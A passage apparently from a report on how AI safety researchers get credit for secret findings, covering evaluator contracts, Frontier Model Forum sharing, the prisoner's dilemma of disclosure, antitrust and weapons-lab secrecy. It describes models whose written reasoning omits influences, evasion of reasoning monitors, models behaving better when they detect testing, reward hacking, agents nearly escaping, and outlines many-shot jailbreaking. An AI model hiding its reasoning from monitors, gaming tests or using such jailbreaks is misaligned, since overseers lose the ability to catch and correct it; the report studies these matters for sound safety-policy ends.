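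Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine developers that break their obligations up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can't avoid this by quietly withdrawing, unless it keeps its model out of Europe. This gives the AI Office much more leverage than METR, which can't even reveal that a company has withdrawn.

The public learns much less. Officials have to protect trade secrets, and the company has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The Code does not require companies to name the researchers behind a finding, and no Model Report that credits individual researchers seems to be public. A finding could therefore change what the AI Office demands of a company without strengthening the CV of the researcher who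 made it.

### The written-reasoning finding in an evaluator's hands

If the company in the running example gives an embedded evaluator its memo and the versions of the model from before and after the training step, the evaluator can check the figure that readers of the redacted paper had to take on trust. It plants new hints and collects, from each version, 50 cases in which the hint changed the answer. If the true rates are 70% and 40%, the standard error, calculated as for the redacted paper, is about 9.5 percentage points. A real drop of 30 points is more than three times that, so the evaluator would have a bit under a 90% chance of getting a statistically significant result. Checking the explanation would take more resources, because somebody would have to train the model again without the step. The evaluator would probably rely on the company's records for that.

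The evaluator's contract would largely determine what it could publish. On terms like METR's at Anthropic, the evaluator could report that a training step had made the written reasoning much less informative, and the company would redact the recipe. The company might have more trouble removing the 70% and 40% figures, unless they fell into one of the agreed categories. On terms like Transluce's at OpenAI, the evaluator couldn't publish the 70% figure, because the earlier version of the model never went on sale. Readers would learn that the current model mentions the hint in about 40% of cases, but not that the earlier version mentioned it more often. On terms like Apollo's, if the evaluator heard about the remedy only by talking to the team, it would need the company's formal confirmation or its own proof to report it.

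If the company told the AI Office that it relied on written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, the drop would be highly relevant to its Model Report. The AI Office could ask what the company was doing about it, but outsiders might not hear the answer.

The four authors would have better evidence of when they made the finding, because the evaluator's files would show when the memo arrived. They would have nothing to cite, however, unless the evaluator named them. It could do so in one sentence stating that these four employees first reported the drop in an internal memo of a given date. That sentence would reveal none of the recipe and would leave the evaluator as the sole author of its judgement. The evaluator would need the authors' consent, since they might not want their names beside bad news about their employer. If they agreed, a future employer could ring the evaluator to confirm who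 had made the finding and when, without learning how the training step works.

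## Findings shared between competing companies

An evaluator can confirm that the training step damaged the model's written reasoning, but it has no model of its own to repair. Other frontier developers have their own models, and some may be training them in a similar way. However, they are also the competitors from whom the company most wants to keep its training method secret.

Competing AI companies share some findings through an industry pool with a written agreement, occasional direct dealings between two companies, and the many staff who know each other. The pool is the best organised of these channels, but it seems to do the least for the people who make the findings.

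### A game with two companies

Suppose two rival developers each make one important safety finding a year, such as a new kind of jailbreak. A company gains 5 points, in arbitrary units, when it hears about the other's finding, because it can fix its own model before anyone exploits the weakness. It loses 2 points when it shares its own finding, because its competitor's product gets better.

| | B shares | B keeps quiet |
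|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
| A keeps quiet | A gets 5, B gets −2 | Both get 0 |

A gains 2 points by keeping quiet whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both keep quiet and get nothing, although they could have had 3 points each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which sensible individual choices leave everyone worse off.

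Reciprocity can solve the problem if the companies expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose each company shares until the other fails to, then stops for good, and the arrangement has a probability d of lasting from one year to the next. Sharing every year brings a company 3/(1 − d) points on average, while keeping quiet brings 5 points this year and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5, that is, when d is at least 40%. More generally, d must be at least c/b, where c is the sender's loss from sharing and b is the recipient's benefit.

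This assumes that each company notices when the other withholds a finding, but a company that says it found nothing this year might be telling the truth. If the other company notices a withheld finding only with probability q, the required value of d rises to c/(c + q(b − c)). At q = 10%, that is 87%, which is a lot to expect in an industry where alliances and market leaders change quickly.

Limiting how the recipient can use a finding reduces what the sender loses by sharing it. Suppose 1.5 of the sender's 2 lost points come from the recipient using the finding to build a more competitive product, and that this use is worth 1 point to the recipient. A rule that allows only safety uses then lowers the recipient's benefit, b, from 5 to 4 and the sender's loss, c, from 2 to 0.5.

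| Minimum chance that the arrangement continues | Other company always notices withholding | Other company notices one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| No limits on use | 40% | 87% |
| Safety uses only | 13% | 59% |

Each company would still rather receive findings than give them, because giving loses it half a point. But cooperation is much easier to maintain as long as the recipient obeys the rule. The rule is hard to obey, because an engineer who has read a rival's method can't forget it when returning to ordinary product work.

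A company may gain by warning a rival of a danger even if the rival shares nothing in return, because a serious accident at one company could bring regulation and public anger down on all of them. American nuclear operators came to this view after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and set up an institute to exchange lessons from their plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the institute. We expect AI companies, likewise, to share information fairly freely about attackers and easily fixed flaws, but much less freely about how they train their models.

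When competing companies share safety findings, all the rewards go to the companies. A researcher whose warning saves a rival company from disaster gets nothing for it unless someone records who gave it.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Some competing AI companies share safety findings through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information about risks from the most capable models. Only members receive this information, so xAI, for example, does not.

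The agreement covers three categories. Vulnerabilities are flaws that could make a model unsafe or insecure, such as jailbreaks or a weakness to poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them. This category also includes information about the attackers and their methods. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or operating autonomously.

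The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from May, lists nine purposes for which a recipient may use what it learns:

1. detecting threats and gathering intelligence on attackers
2. developing models safely, for instance by generating training data that closes a known safety gap
3. planning responses to incidents
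4. designing safety and security evaluations
5. strengthening safeguards against known attacks
6. safety research
7. writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures
8. monitoring systems for misuse and unauthorised access
9. finding and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems

The permitted uses don't include marketing or general product improvement. But training data that makes a model harder to jailbreak also makes the model easier to sell to a bank, so safety work will often be hard to separate from product work. The brief doesn't explain how anyone checks that recipients obey the limits or what happens to a company that breaks them.

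Permission to use findings in safety research could cause trouble over credit. Suppose OpenAI's researchers design an experiment around something Anthropic told them. The brief doesn't state whether they may publish the result or must acknowledge the source of the idea. At worst, researchers could scoop the team that had helped them. The confidentiality terms may well prevent this, but the Forum has apparently published only descriptions of the agreement, not its text.

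The brief also says nothing about naming the people behind a finding. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page links to the original announcement and a progress update from February 2026, but neither mentions it. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the written evidence that the Forum's executive director gave to a congressional subcommittee in June, doesn't mention it either. The announcement comes closest, since it describes how the Forum helped to notify "researcher counterparts" at other companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. Those researchers presumably knew whose work they were hearing about, but this was a courtesy between colleagues that no rule required.

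The Frontier Model Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling prompts that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. According to the May brief, shared information has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

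The Forum gives no example of such an improvement and no figures. Outsiders can't tell whether members share ten findings a week or ten a year, or whether one company supplies most of them. The general claim is believable, since a list of jailbreaks is easy to share and obviously useful, but the only evidence for it comes from the organisation that runs the scheme. Project Zero shows that a security team can disclose much more without helping attackers. The Forum could publish the number of findings in each category, the number of members that contributed and the typical time to a fix.

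The brief defends keeping the scheme small on the grounds that narrow categories let the Forum put teams working on the same problem directly in touch, so they don't have to search through irrelevant reports. The Forum plans to admit other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments, but in May it still described the sharing as a pilot among its six members.

### Which findings fit the categories

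The categories suit findings about attackers and dangerous abilities much better than findings about how to train a trustworthy model.

| Finding | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on several companies' models | Yes, as a vulnerability |
| A criminal group's method of stealing model weights | Yes, as a threat |
| A test showing that a model can help a novice make a pathogen | Yes, as a capability of concern |
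| A model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested | Arguably, as a vulnerability |
| A training step makes written reasoning less informative | Arguably, as a vulnerability |
| A training method reduces reward hacking | Probably not |
| A new way to study what goes on inside a model | Probably not |

These readings rely on the Forum's short public definitions, and the full agreement may be clearer. But the findings at the bottom of the table are among those a company has most reason to keep secret, because they improve both safety and the product.

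In the running example, the fall from 70 to 40 is the easiest part to share. The Forum defines a vulnerability as something that "may compromise the safety, security, or intended functionality" of a model, and a company that monitors written reasoning has a problem if the reasoning leaves more out. However, all the Forum's examples involve attempts to get past a model's safeguards, whereas here the company's own training caused the problem. The definition could be read either way, and because the agreement is voluntary, the company's own reading will usually prevail.

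Suppose that revealing the recipe would lose the company 6 points and gain a rival only 5. Trading recipes on those terms would never be worthwhile, even if both companies always reciprocated, because together they would lose a point each time. They would do better to leave the recipe out and share the test. A rival could plant hints in its own questions, run them on versions of its model from before and after each training step, and learn within days whether it has the same problem. If it does, it might ask for the remedy and offer something in return. A brief warning with a good test could therefore give other developers much of the benefit while doing little harm to the company.

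A similar case outside the example involves Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three former OpenAI employees whose dismissal came up in the discussion of evaluators. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, they mention that Korbak had worked on finding the root cause of a drop in the monitorability of written reasoning in the company's Astra-class models. (Monitorability means how well someone can catch bad behaviour by reading what the model writes.) Other developers would want to know the cause, but neither the letter nor OpenAI's reply reveals whether OpenAI has told them. In the reply, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI did agree that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry.

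### Two companies test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that direct contact between competitors can bring researchers ordinary scientific credit. In June and July 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings on 27 August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. It concluded that o3, a model trained to reason before answering, was about as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help with dangerous requests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's but less good at resisting jailbreaks. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to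 answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined far fewer but got more wrong.

Each company published some results favorable to its competitor, which makes the exercise more credible than a typical vendor's evaluation of a rival's product. Anthropic's report lists eight authors, with Samuel Bowman first and Nicholas Carlini last, and they can all cite it like any other paper.

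This was possible partly because the tested models were already on sale, so neither company had to reveal much about its training. The same limitation would make such an exchange only moderately useful in the running example, since a rival, like any other outsider, could measure only the 40. The results also dated quickly, since both companies had released newer models by the time the reports appeared.

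A few weeks before publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. That exception resembles the Forum's limits on use because a competitor may study whether the model is safe but may not use it to build a better product.

Cross-lab briefings are much harder to study, because a private briefing leaves no public trace if the finding is never published. In the best-documented case, Anthropic briefed other developers about a technique called many-shot jailbreaking before publishing it in April 2024. An attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model then answers a real one. The technique worked on several companies' models. The briefing gave other developers time to prepare, and the researchers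 later published a paper under their own names at a major conference.

Nobody can say how often companies give such briefings and then publish nothing, because the public record would look much the same whether they did it often or rarely. A briefing could still help its authors claim credit if they put their names and the date on the slides. The rival's copy would be better evidence of priority than their own employer's files, since the rival would presumably have preferred to make the finding itself.

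### What staff tell each other

Some findings reach competitors without the company deciding to share them. Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, described this in a 1987 study of American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. Engineers at competing firms routinely helped each other with production problems. An engineer usually helped if the know-how didn't seem vital to the firm's competitive position and the person asking seemed likely to return the favour.

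Von Hippel analysed this trade as a prisoner's dilemma too, but the dilemma is easier to escape when people know each other, because they soon notice which of their friends never has anything useful to offer. The engineer who solved the problem also gets the thanks, the favour in return and possibly a job offer. This is real credit, but only a small circle knows about it and outsiders can't check it.

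AI researchers are well placed to trade in the same way, because so many of them live around San Francisco and change employers often. The former OpenAI researcher who spoke of breakthroughs diffusing informally was probably describing something like it. But there is little direct evidence of what they share. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) reports that he has had hundreds of conversations since leaving Anthropic about three months earlier, many of them with people at other AI companies, and was surprised by how much they changed his views. His surprise suggests that he heard much less from outsiders while he worked there. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) summarises his argument that Anthropic's example won't influence its competitors much without trust and communication between them. Neither source shows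 whether the conversations included technical findings.

This kind of trading depends on employers tolerating it, and OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers may have made others more cautious. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers claim in their letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described.

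The dismissals are weak evidence that OpenAI punishes contact with competitors. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's sources as saying that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, not with a rival. But this may not much reassure colleagues deciding whether to answer a question from a friend at Anthropic. The steel engineers could judge for themselves what was vital to their firm, whereas a researcher who might lose a job by misjudging it has good reason to say nothing.

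### Model copying and antitrust law

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a better one without permission (carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). Anthropic had named three Chinese companies it accused of doing this to Claude. According to an anonymous source, US officials estimate that the practice costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year.

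There is a safety argument for this cooperation, because the copies may lack the originals' safeguards. But it is an easy case for the sharing game, since all three companies lose customers to the copies and a company gives up almost nothing by telling a rival which accounts look suspicious. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether they would share a finding that gave one of them an advantage over the others.

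The companies limited even what they shared about copying attempts, because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court may treat an exchange of sensitive business information as evidence of such an agreement. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. But in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Sharing signs of a copying attempt looks fairly safe under the 2014 statement. A joint decision to cut off the same customers would be riskier, because it could look like a boycott.

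In his June testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also asked when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to a government agency. Companies that are unsure about these rules tend to follow the most cautious legal advice they receive.

The companies disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company needed no antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's Amodei thought the government would have to grant a narrow one. They may have been talking about different kinds of cooperation. Amodei wanted companies to agree on the pace of development, which is much closer to what antitrust law forbids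 than sharing jailbreaks is. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google have already been sued for allegedly agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly.

Telling other developers that a training step makes written reasoning less informative should carry little antitrust risk. But if the developers all then promise not to use the step, they have agreed on how to build their products, and a plaintiff could argue that the agreement deprives customers of better models. The industry-wide commitment to monitorability that OpenAI has endorsed would face the same objection.

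Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that might help. It would cover sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. A finding about failing oversight could plausibly count as information about loss of control. The proposal is now part of the annual defence bill, but Claims Journal rated the chances of any AI measure passing before the end of 2026 as slim.

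The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, also states that they will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this could be the most important sentence in the document if it works as the waiver Amodei wanted. It may well discourage federal officials from suing, but it is less likely to stop private plaintiffs, because a voluntary accord doesn't change the law they sue under.

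### The proposed exchange for near misses

Most organisations that run AI agents don't belong to the Forum. On 4 August 2026 a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by Nvidia proposed a much wider scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Under the draft described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, participants would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, promptly notify affected organisations and analyse together what had gone wrong. The exchange could then publish tests, detection rules and other guidance for everyone, and no single vendor would control its findings.

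Prompt notification would help with the weakest point in the sharing game, which is that a company can withhold a finding without anyone noticing. But it works only if someone can tell that an incident has happened, because an organisation that hides one altogether won't notify anybody.

The plan includes near misses, in which an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that these never make the news, even though other organisations running similar agents would learn a lot from them. He added that they often have no patch and no vulnerability number. This is a problem for credit as well as for defence, because the advisories that name security researchers depend on having a fix to announce.

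The proposal emphasises learning over blame, which is sensible but tends to work against naming anyone. NASA's reporting system for American aviation removes identifying details so that pilots can admit mistakes without fear. A company employee who reports that an agent nearly escaped may want the same protection. The exchange could keep that employee anonymous and still name, on the published guidance, the analyst who works out why it happened.

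The exchange was still a draft in August, and its backers were inviting others to help write the rules. As described, it would have no obvious place for the finding about written reasoning, because the team discovered the drop in an experiment and nothing went wrong in use. The finding would qualify more easily if an agent had done something it shouldn't and the company's monitor had missed the action because the agent left it out of its reasoning. It would be unreasonable to wait for such a failure before sharing the finding.

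### A standards authority without a government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that they hope to launch it by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors.

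The Authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. FINRA has two advantages that the Authority would lack. Most brokers have to join it by law, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Nobody has yet announced what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

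In late September, the founders still hadn't decided whether the Authority would test models itself or only write the standards, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026), a Bengali account of The Information's reporting. If it tested models, its staff would see non-public evidence from several rivals and might notice that two of them had the same problem. If it only wrote standards, it would depend on companies volunteering what they knew.

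Standards could still be a good outlet for the hint test in the running example, which contains nothing secret. An authority could require every developer to run the test before and after major changes in training. Whether the team got any credit would depend on how the authority published it. Internet standards carry the names of the engineers who wrote them, while international industrial standards usually carry only the name of the organisation. If the authority named the test's four authors, they could get credit for a test that every large AI company used, and their employer could keep its recipe secret.

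## Recognition in weapons laboratories and industrial research

If the four authors' names never appear on anything public, their reputations will depend on the few people allowed to read their memo. American nuclear weapons scientists have worked this way since the 1940s, long enough for historians and anthropologists to study the results. Companies have also long hired scientists into jobs where they can't publish, and economists have tried to measure how much extra pay those scientists want in return.

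### Journals and conferences for cleared readers

The weapons laboratories recreated some of the institutions of open science. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes a "classified community" in the American national laboratories, made up of secret conferences and publications and interlocking committees. Westwick thinks scientists accepted secrecy as a practical and patriotic response to the Cold War.

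A classified journal works much like an ordinary one, except that its readers need a security clearance. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the laboratories, published one called *Reactor Science and Technology*. The Pentagon later published the *Journal of Defense Research*, and the National Security Agency started a technical journal for its own staff in 1956. Scientists from different laboratories also presented results to each other at closed conferences, and people who sat on several committees carried news between them.

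An article in such a journal has a date and usually an author, and a cleared colleague can point out a mistake in it. That is much more than the memo in the running example offers. But the author can't show the article to anyone outside, and declassification doesn't always help. When the National Security Agency released old articles from its journals, it blacked out some authors' names.

Galison estimated in *Removing Knowledge* that the Library of Congress held about 7.5 billion pages, and he thought the classified literature was very probably much larger. Any one classified document has few readers, though, because a scientist who wants to see top-secret material is supposed to show a need to know it as well as hold a clearance. This rule excludes casual readers from neighbouring fields, who might spot an error or find an unexpected use.

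Some scientists thought the work suffered. Debra Rosenthal interviewed staff at the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories for a 1990 book. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for disarmament, reproduces parts of it in *Working with Secrets*. A young weapons designer told Rosenthal that his group had "no peer review" and that people could do very bad technical work without anyone knowing. He was disgruntled and hoping to leave, so he may have exaggerated. Colleagues did argue over designs in internal reviews, and Los Alamos and its rival Livermore now check each other's assessments of stockpiled warheads.

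### How weapons designers earned their standing

The designers also had a judge that cared nothing for clearances. A test device exploded roughly as its designer had predicted or it didn't.

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist and former anti-nuclear activist, moved to Livermore in 1987 to study the scientists there, according to MIT News. He later told the campaigner Helen Caldicott, in *Designed for death*, that until 1992 life at the laboratory was organised around designing and testing new weapons. Designers lived to find ways to make a weapon smaller and lighter or to get more yield out of less material. A designer who took an idea all the way to a successful test gained the respect of colleagues who knew how hard that was.

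Gusterson's 2003 chapter "The Death of the Authors of Death" is about prestige and creativity among weapons scientists, who can't sign their main creations in public. Gusterson (2005) notes that designers' names were largely unknown outside the weapons bureaucracy, and that even people inside it knew only part of the designers' achievements. Much of a designer's reputation spread among colleagues by word of mouth. This can work well among a few hundred people who see each other for decades, but it depends on those people staying.

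Secrecy also gave weapons designers little reason to write down what they knew. In the 1990s the laboratories had to interview and film ageing designers, because much of what they knew about judging a design was not in any report. Secrecy was only part of the cause, since some skills are hard to put into words. But an academic who wants credit for a method has to describe it well enough for strangers to use it, and the designers were under much less pressure to do so.

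Rank also brought prestige. In *At Peace With The Bomb*, a physicist from one of the laboratories writes that the top managers were motivated by the power and prestige of their positions. A scientist whose achievements are secret can still list a senior title on a CV.

The US Department of Energy has given its Defense Programs Awards of Excellence since the 1980s, mostly to teams. It has also given its most prestigious prize, the Enrico Fermi Award, for work that the public can't read. One of the three winners in 2003 was Seymour Sack, a Livermore designer whose ideas went into many American warheads. The other two, John Bahcall and Raymond Davis, had studied neutrinos from the sun. Anyone can read Bahcall's and Davis's papers and judge whether they deserved the award, but for Sack, outsiders have a general description of his work and the government's word. That is still fairly good evidence,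 since the judges had little to gain from choosing a mediocre designer.

An AI company could copy this cheaply by giving the four authors a named prize for "an important finding about the reliability of written reasoning" and letting them say so publicly. The prize's value would depend on who chose the winners. A prize from their own employer would look like a compliment, while one from a jury that included outside scientists would be closer to Sack's.

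### Reputations outside the fence

Most weapons designers didn't win the Fermi Award, and leaving was hard for them. In excerpts that LASG reproduces, one man said, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to ..." According to the same excerpts, scientists couldn't list classified projects on a public résumé. A Los Alamos scientist remembered his doctoral supervisor warning him that he would be lost to civilisation, and some academics refused to send drafts of their papers to people doing secret work.

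An author collected these complaints and a hostile organisation then selected from them, so we can't infer from them how many scientists felt trapped. Secrecy could still plausibly trap scientists. After ten years of secret work, a physicist has a ten-year gap in their public record, and a university can't tell whether they did brilliant work or very little in that time.

Richard Garwin didn't need credit for his secret work on the hydrogen bomb, because he also had an open research career. In 1951, aged 23, he turned the idea behind the bomb into the design for its first full test, which destroyed a Pacific island the next year. Few people outside weapons work knew of his role until 2001, when the *New York Times* published an account that the physicist Edward Teller had recorded in 1979. By then Garwin had been famous among physicists for decades, mainly for research he had published while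 working at IBM.

Historians still dispute who deserves credit for the idea itself. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam both signed the March 1951 report that set it out, but Teller later denied that Ulam had contributed much. The report has a reliable date and two names, but large parts of it remain secret, so outsiders can't use it to work out who thought of what. The team in the running example, whose memo has four names on it, might have the same trouble if it put off describing each person's contribution.

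Scientists in the atomic energy programme could sometimes get a paper declassified. Scientists themselves refereed this process, according to *Secret science* (1950), which Manley wrote partly for colleagues waiting helplessly for a decision on their papers. Laboratory staff have also published much physics that was never secret. For someone who might want to leave, this open work probably mattered more than classified reports. Similarly, a safety researcher who can publish one paper in three is in a far better position than one who can't publish at all.

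### Job offers with and without the right to publish

Weapons scientists chose their jobs for many reasons, including patriotism, pay and access to equipment nobody else had, so we can't tell from their careers how much they minded not publishing. The economist Scott Stern addressed this problem in a 2004 study by comparing different job offers made to the same scientist.

Comparing pay across different scientists can give the wrong answer about whether they give up pay to publish, because the ablest ones tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose Ann gets three offers of $100,000 from employers that allow publishing and one of $120,000 from an employer that doesn't. Ben, who is less sought after, gets one offer of $60,000 with publishing and three of $75,000 without. The offers with publishing average $90,000 and the others $86,250, so publishing seems to go with higher pay. But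 both Ann and Ben would earn less by taking a job that let them publish.

Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing a first postdoctoral post and looking for a long-term job. *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Williams (2015), describes the design. The main sample was 164 offers to 66 people who each had more than one. Stern recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it encouraged it, and whether the scientist could continue existing research. A simple comparison across everyone gave the same sign as Ann and Ben's averages. When he compared offers to the same person, the more science-friendly offers paid less, even when he left out universities. An early version of the study, from 1999, estimated that employers that allowed publishing paid about 25% less.

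Williams calls the method very innovative and lists several assumptions it needs, such as that all the offers are equally serious and that employers that allow publishing aren't also more attractive in some way the survey missed. Stern tested some of these assumptions and found that accepted and rejected offers looked similar. But the sample was only 66 biologists in the 1990s, all of whom had already chosen to spend extra years in academic research.

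### Scientists who would give up publishing for nothing

Because an average discount could hide very different preferences, Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach surveyed people before they had any job offers. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) uses answers from more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. In this line of research, they ask each person for the lowest salary they would accept for an industrial job that allows publishing, and for a similar job that doesn't. The difference is the extra pay that person would want for giving up publication.

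Some candidates wouldn't give up the freedom to publish for virtually any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would do so for no extra pay. Scientists evidently also sort themselves before they apply for jobs. *PhD scientists' academic orientation and self-selection into research careers in industry* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010), a survey of over 400 doctoral students, found that those who preferred industry had a weaker "taste for science", which includes the wish to publish and to win recognition from peers.

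A company could therefore staff secret projects without paying much extra, if it hired people who didn't mind. But people who rated their own ability highly, and those trained at top institutions, put a higher price on publishing. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, an earlier study of 1,400 junior life scientists, conclude that a company is unlikely to recruit top scientists unless it offers them the chance to publish. These scientists also expect higher pay wherever they work, so they are expensive to hire even if they can publish.

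The survey respondents did not have to act on their answers. A doctoral candidate who says they don't care about publishing may change their mind after five years of unpublished work, and one who says they wouldn't give it up at any price may reconsider when they get a real offer. The choice in the survey was also simpler than the one at most AI companies, where a researcher might expect some papers to be published, some to be delayed and others never to appear.

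### What extra pay can and can't replace

Under Stern's own model, a company would be wrong to treat his 25% as the price of scientific credit and assume that paying its researchers 25% more would make up for its loss.

Let α be the yearly value that a scientist places on being allowed to take part in open science, and let β be the amount by which doing so makes the scientist more productive. The scientist receives a share φ of that gain in wages. Leaving ability aside, the difference in pay between an open job and a closed one is

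Δw = φβ − α

Suppose openness is worth $30,000 to the scientist (α) and raises productivity by $20,000 (β), and the scientist gets half of that gain. The open job then pays $20,000 less than the closed one. An economist who sees only this gap will underestimate the value of openness by a third, because the scientist's share of the productivity gain adds $10,000 to the open wage.

Employers that let Stern's biologists publish often let them continue their own research too, so part of the pay gap may reflect the freedom to choose projects. Williams describes a later model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein in which scientists demand a premium for giving up this control. Similarly, the huge salaries at AI companies don't measure the price of secrecy alone, because they also pay for scarce skills and perhaps for long hours.

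How well money can replace publication depends on why scientists want to publish. Some want a public record because it leads to better-paid jobs, and for them money is a fairly good substitute. Others want to add to what the world knows, and *The Price of Silence* reports that they ask for a larger premium. Many safety researchers presumably belong to this second group. They might be happier with a low-profile briefing that led three rival companies to fix their models than with a bonus, even if neither helped their CVs.

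A researcher's salary does not compensate the people who never get to read a withheld finding. If a researcher accepts $50,000 to keep quiet about a training step that damages models' written reasoning, the money makes up only for the researcher's own loss, and other developers may go on using that step.

Restricting publication also hurts the employer, because managers often can't judge how good their scientists are, and outside readers will do some of that work for free. Rebecca Henderson and Iain Cockburn found in 1994 that large drug companies that promoted scientists partly on their standing in the wider scientific community were more productive at discovering drugs. The companies might have differed in other ways, but outside evaluation is a sensible explanation. An AI company that stops its safety researchers from publishing needs another way to tell which of them are good.

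### Promotion and hiring at AI companies

There appears to be no systematic evidence from 2025 or 2026 on how AI companies judge and promote researchers whose work stays internal, or on how much a missing publication record hurts those researchers when they change jobs. The available evidence consists of a handful of anecdotes and some company documents, and little of it concerns safety work.

French-Owen said that OpenAI promoted people for having good ideas and carrying them out, which suggests that internal work can count for a lot while a researcher stays at the company. The anonymous DeepMind scientist who said that being unable to publish destroys a researcher's career was presumably thinking about what happens after the researcher leaves, so both could be right.

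The best evidence that secret work can earn researchers recognition from a competitor comes from Meta's mid-2025 recruitment drive. In a memo that reporters obtained, Mark Zuckerberg introduced eleven researchers and engineers whom Meta had hired from other companies for its new superintelligence group. He described most of them by the models or products they had helped to build, such as GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini, rather than by their papers. Several had worked on training methods that their former employers had never explained in detail, but Meta evidently knew of their reputations.

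This shouldn't reassure safety researchers much. Anybody could use GPT-4o and see that its builders had done impressive work, just as cleared colleagues could see that a bomb had worked. The success of a safety finding is harder to see, because it often consists of preventing something from happening. The recruits also already had some public credit, since many had published papers and OpenAI had named the contributors to several of its major models.

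Such a list is a compromise, much like film credits. It records a date, names the people and sometimes gives their roles, but it need not reveal how anything works. A company could list the four authors in a model's credits under "monitoring of written reasoning" without revealing how it trained the model. A reader wouldn't learn whether the four had found a serious problem or run a few routine tests, and would still want a reference from someone who knew what they had done.

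Anthropic's careers page has encouraged applicants to put independent research, a good blog post or open-source work at the top of their CVs. This is less demanding than a university's standard, since none of these has to get past a journal, but recruiters can look at all of them, whereas they can't see an internal memo. Korbak and Balesni, who led the open 2025 paper on monitoring written reasoning, both later worked at OpenAI, which is consistent with open work helping researchers get hired, although they may have been hired for other reasons.

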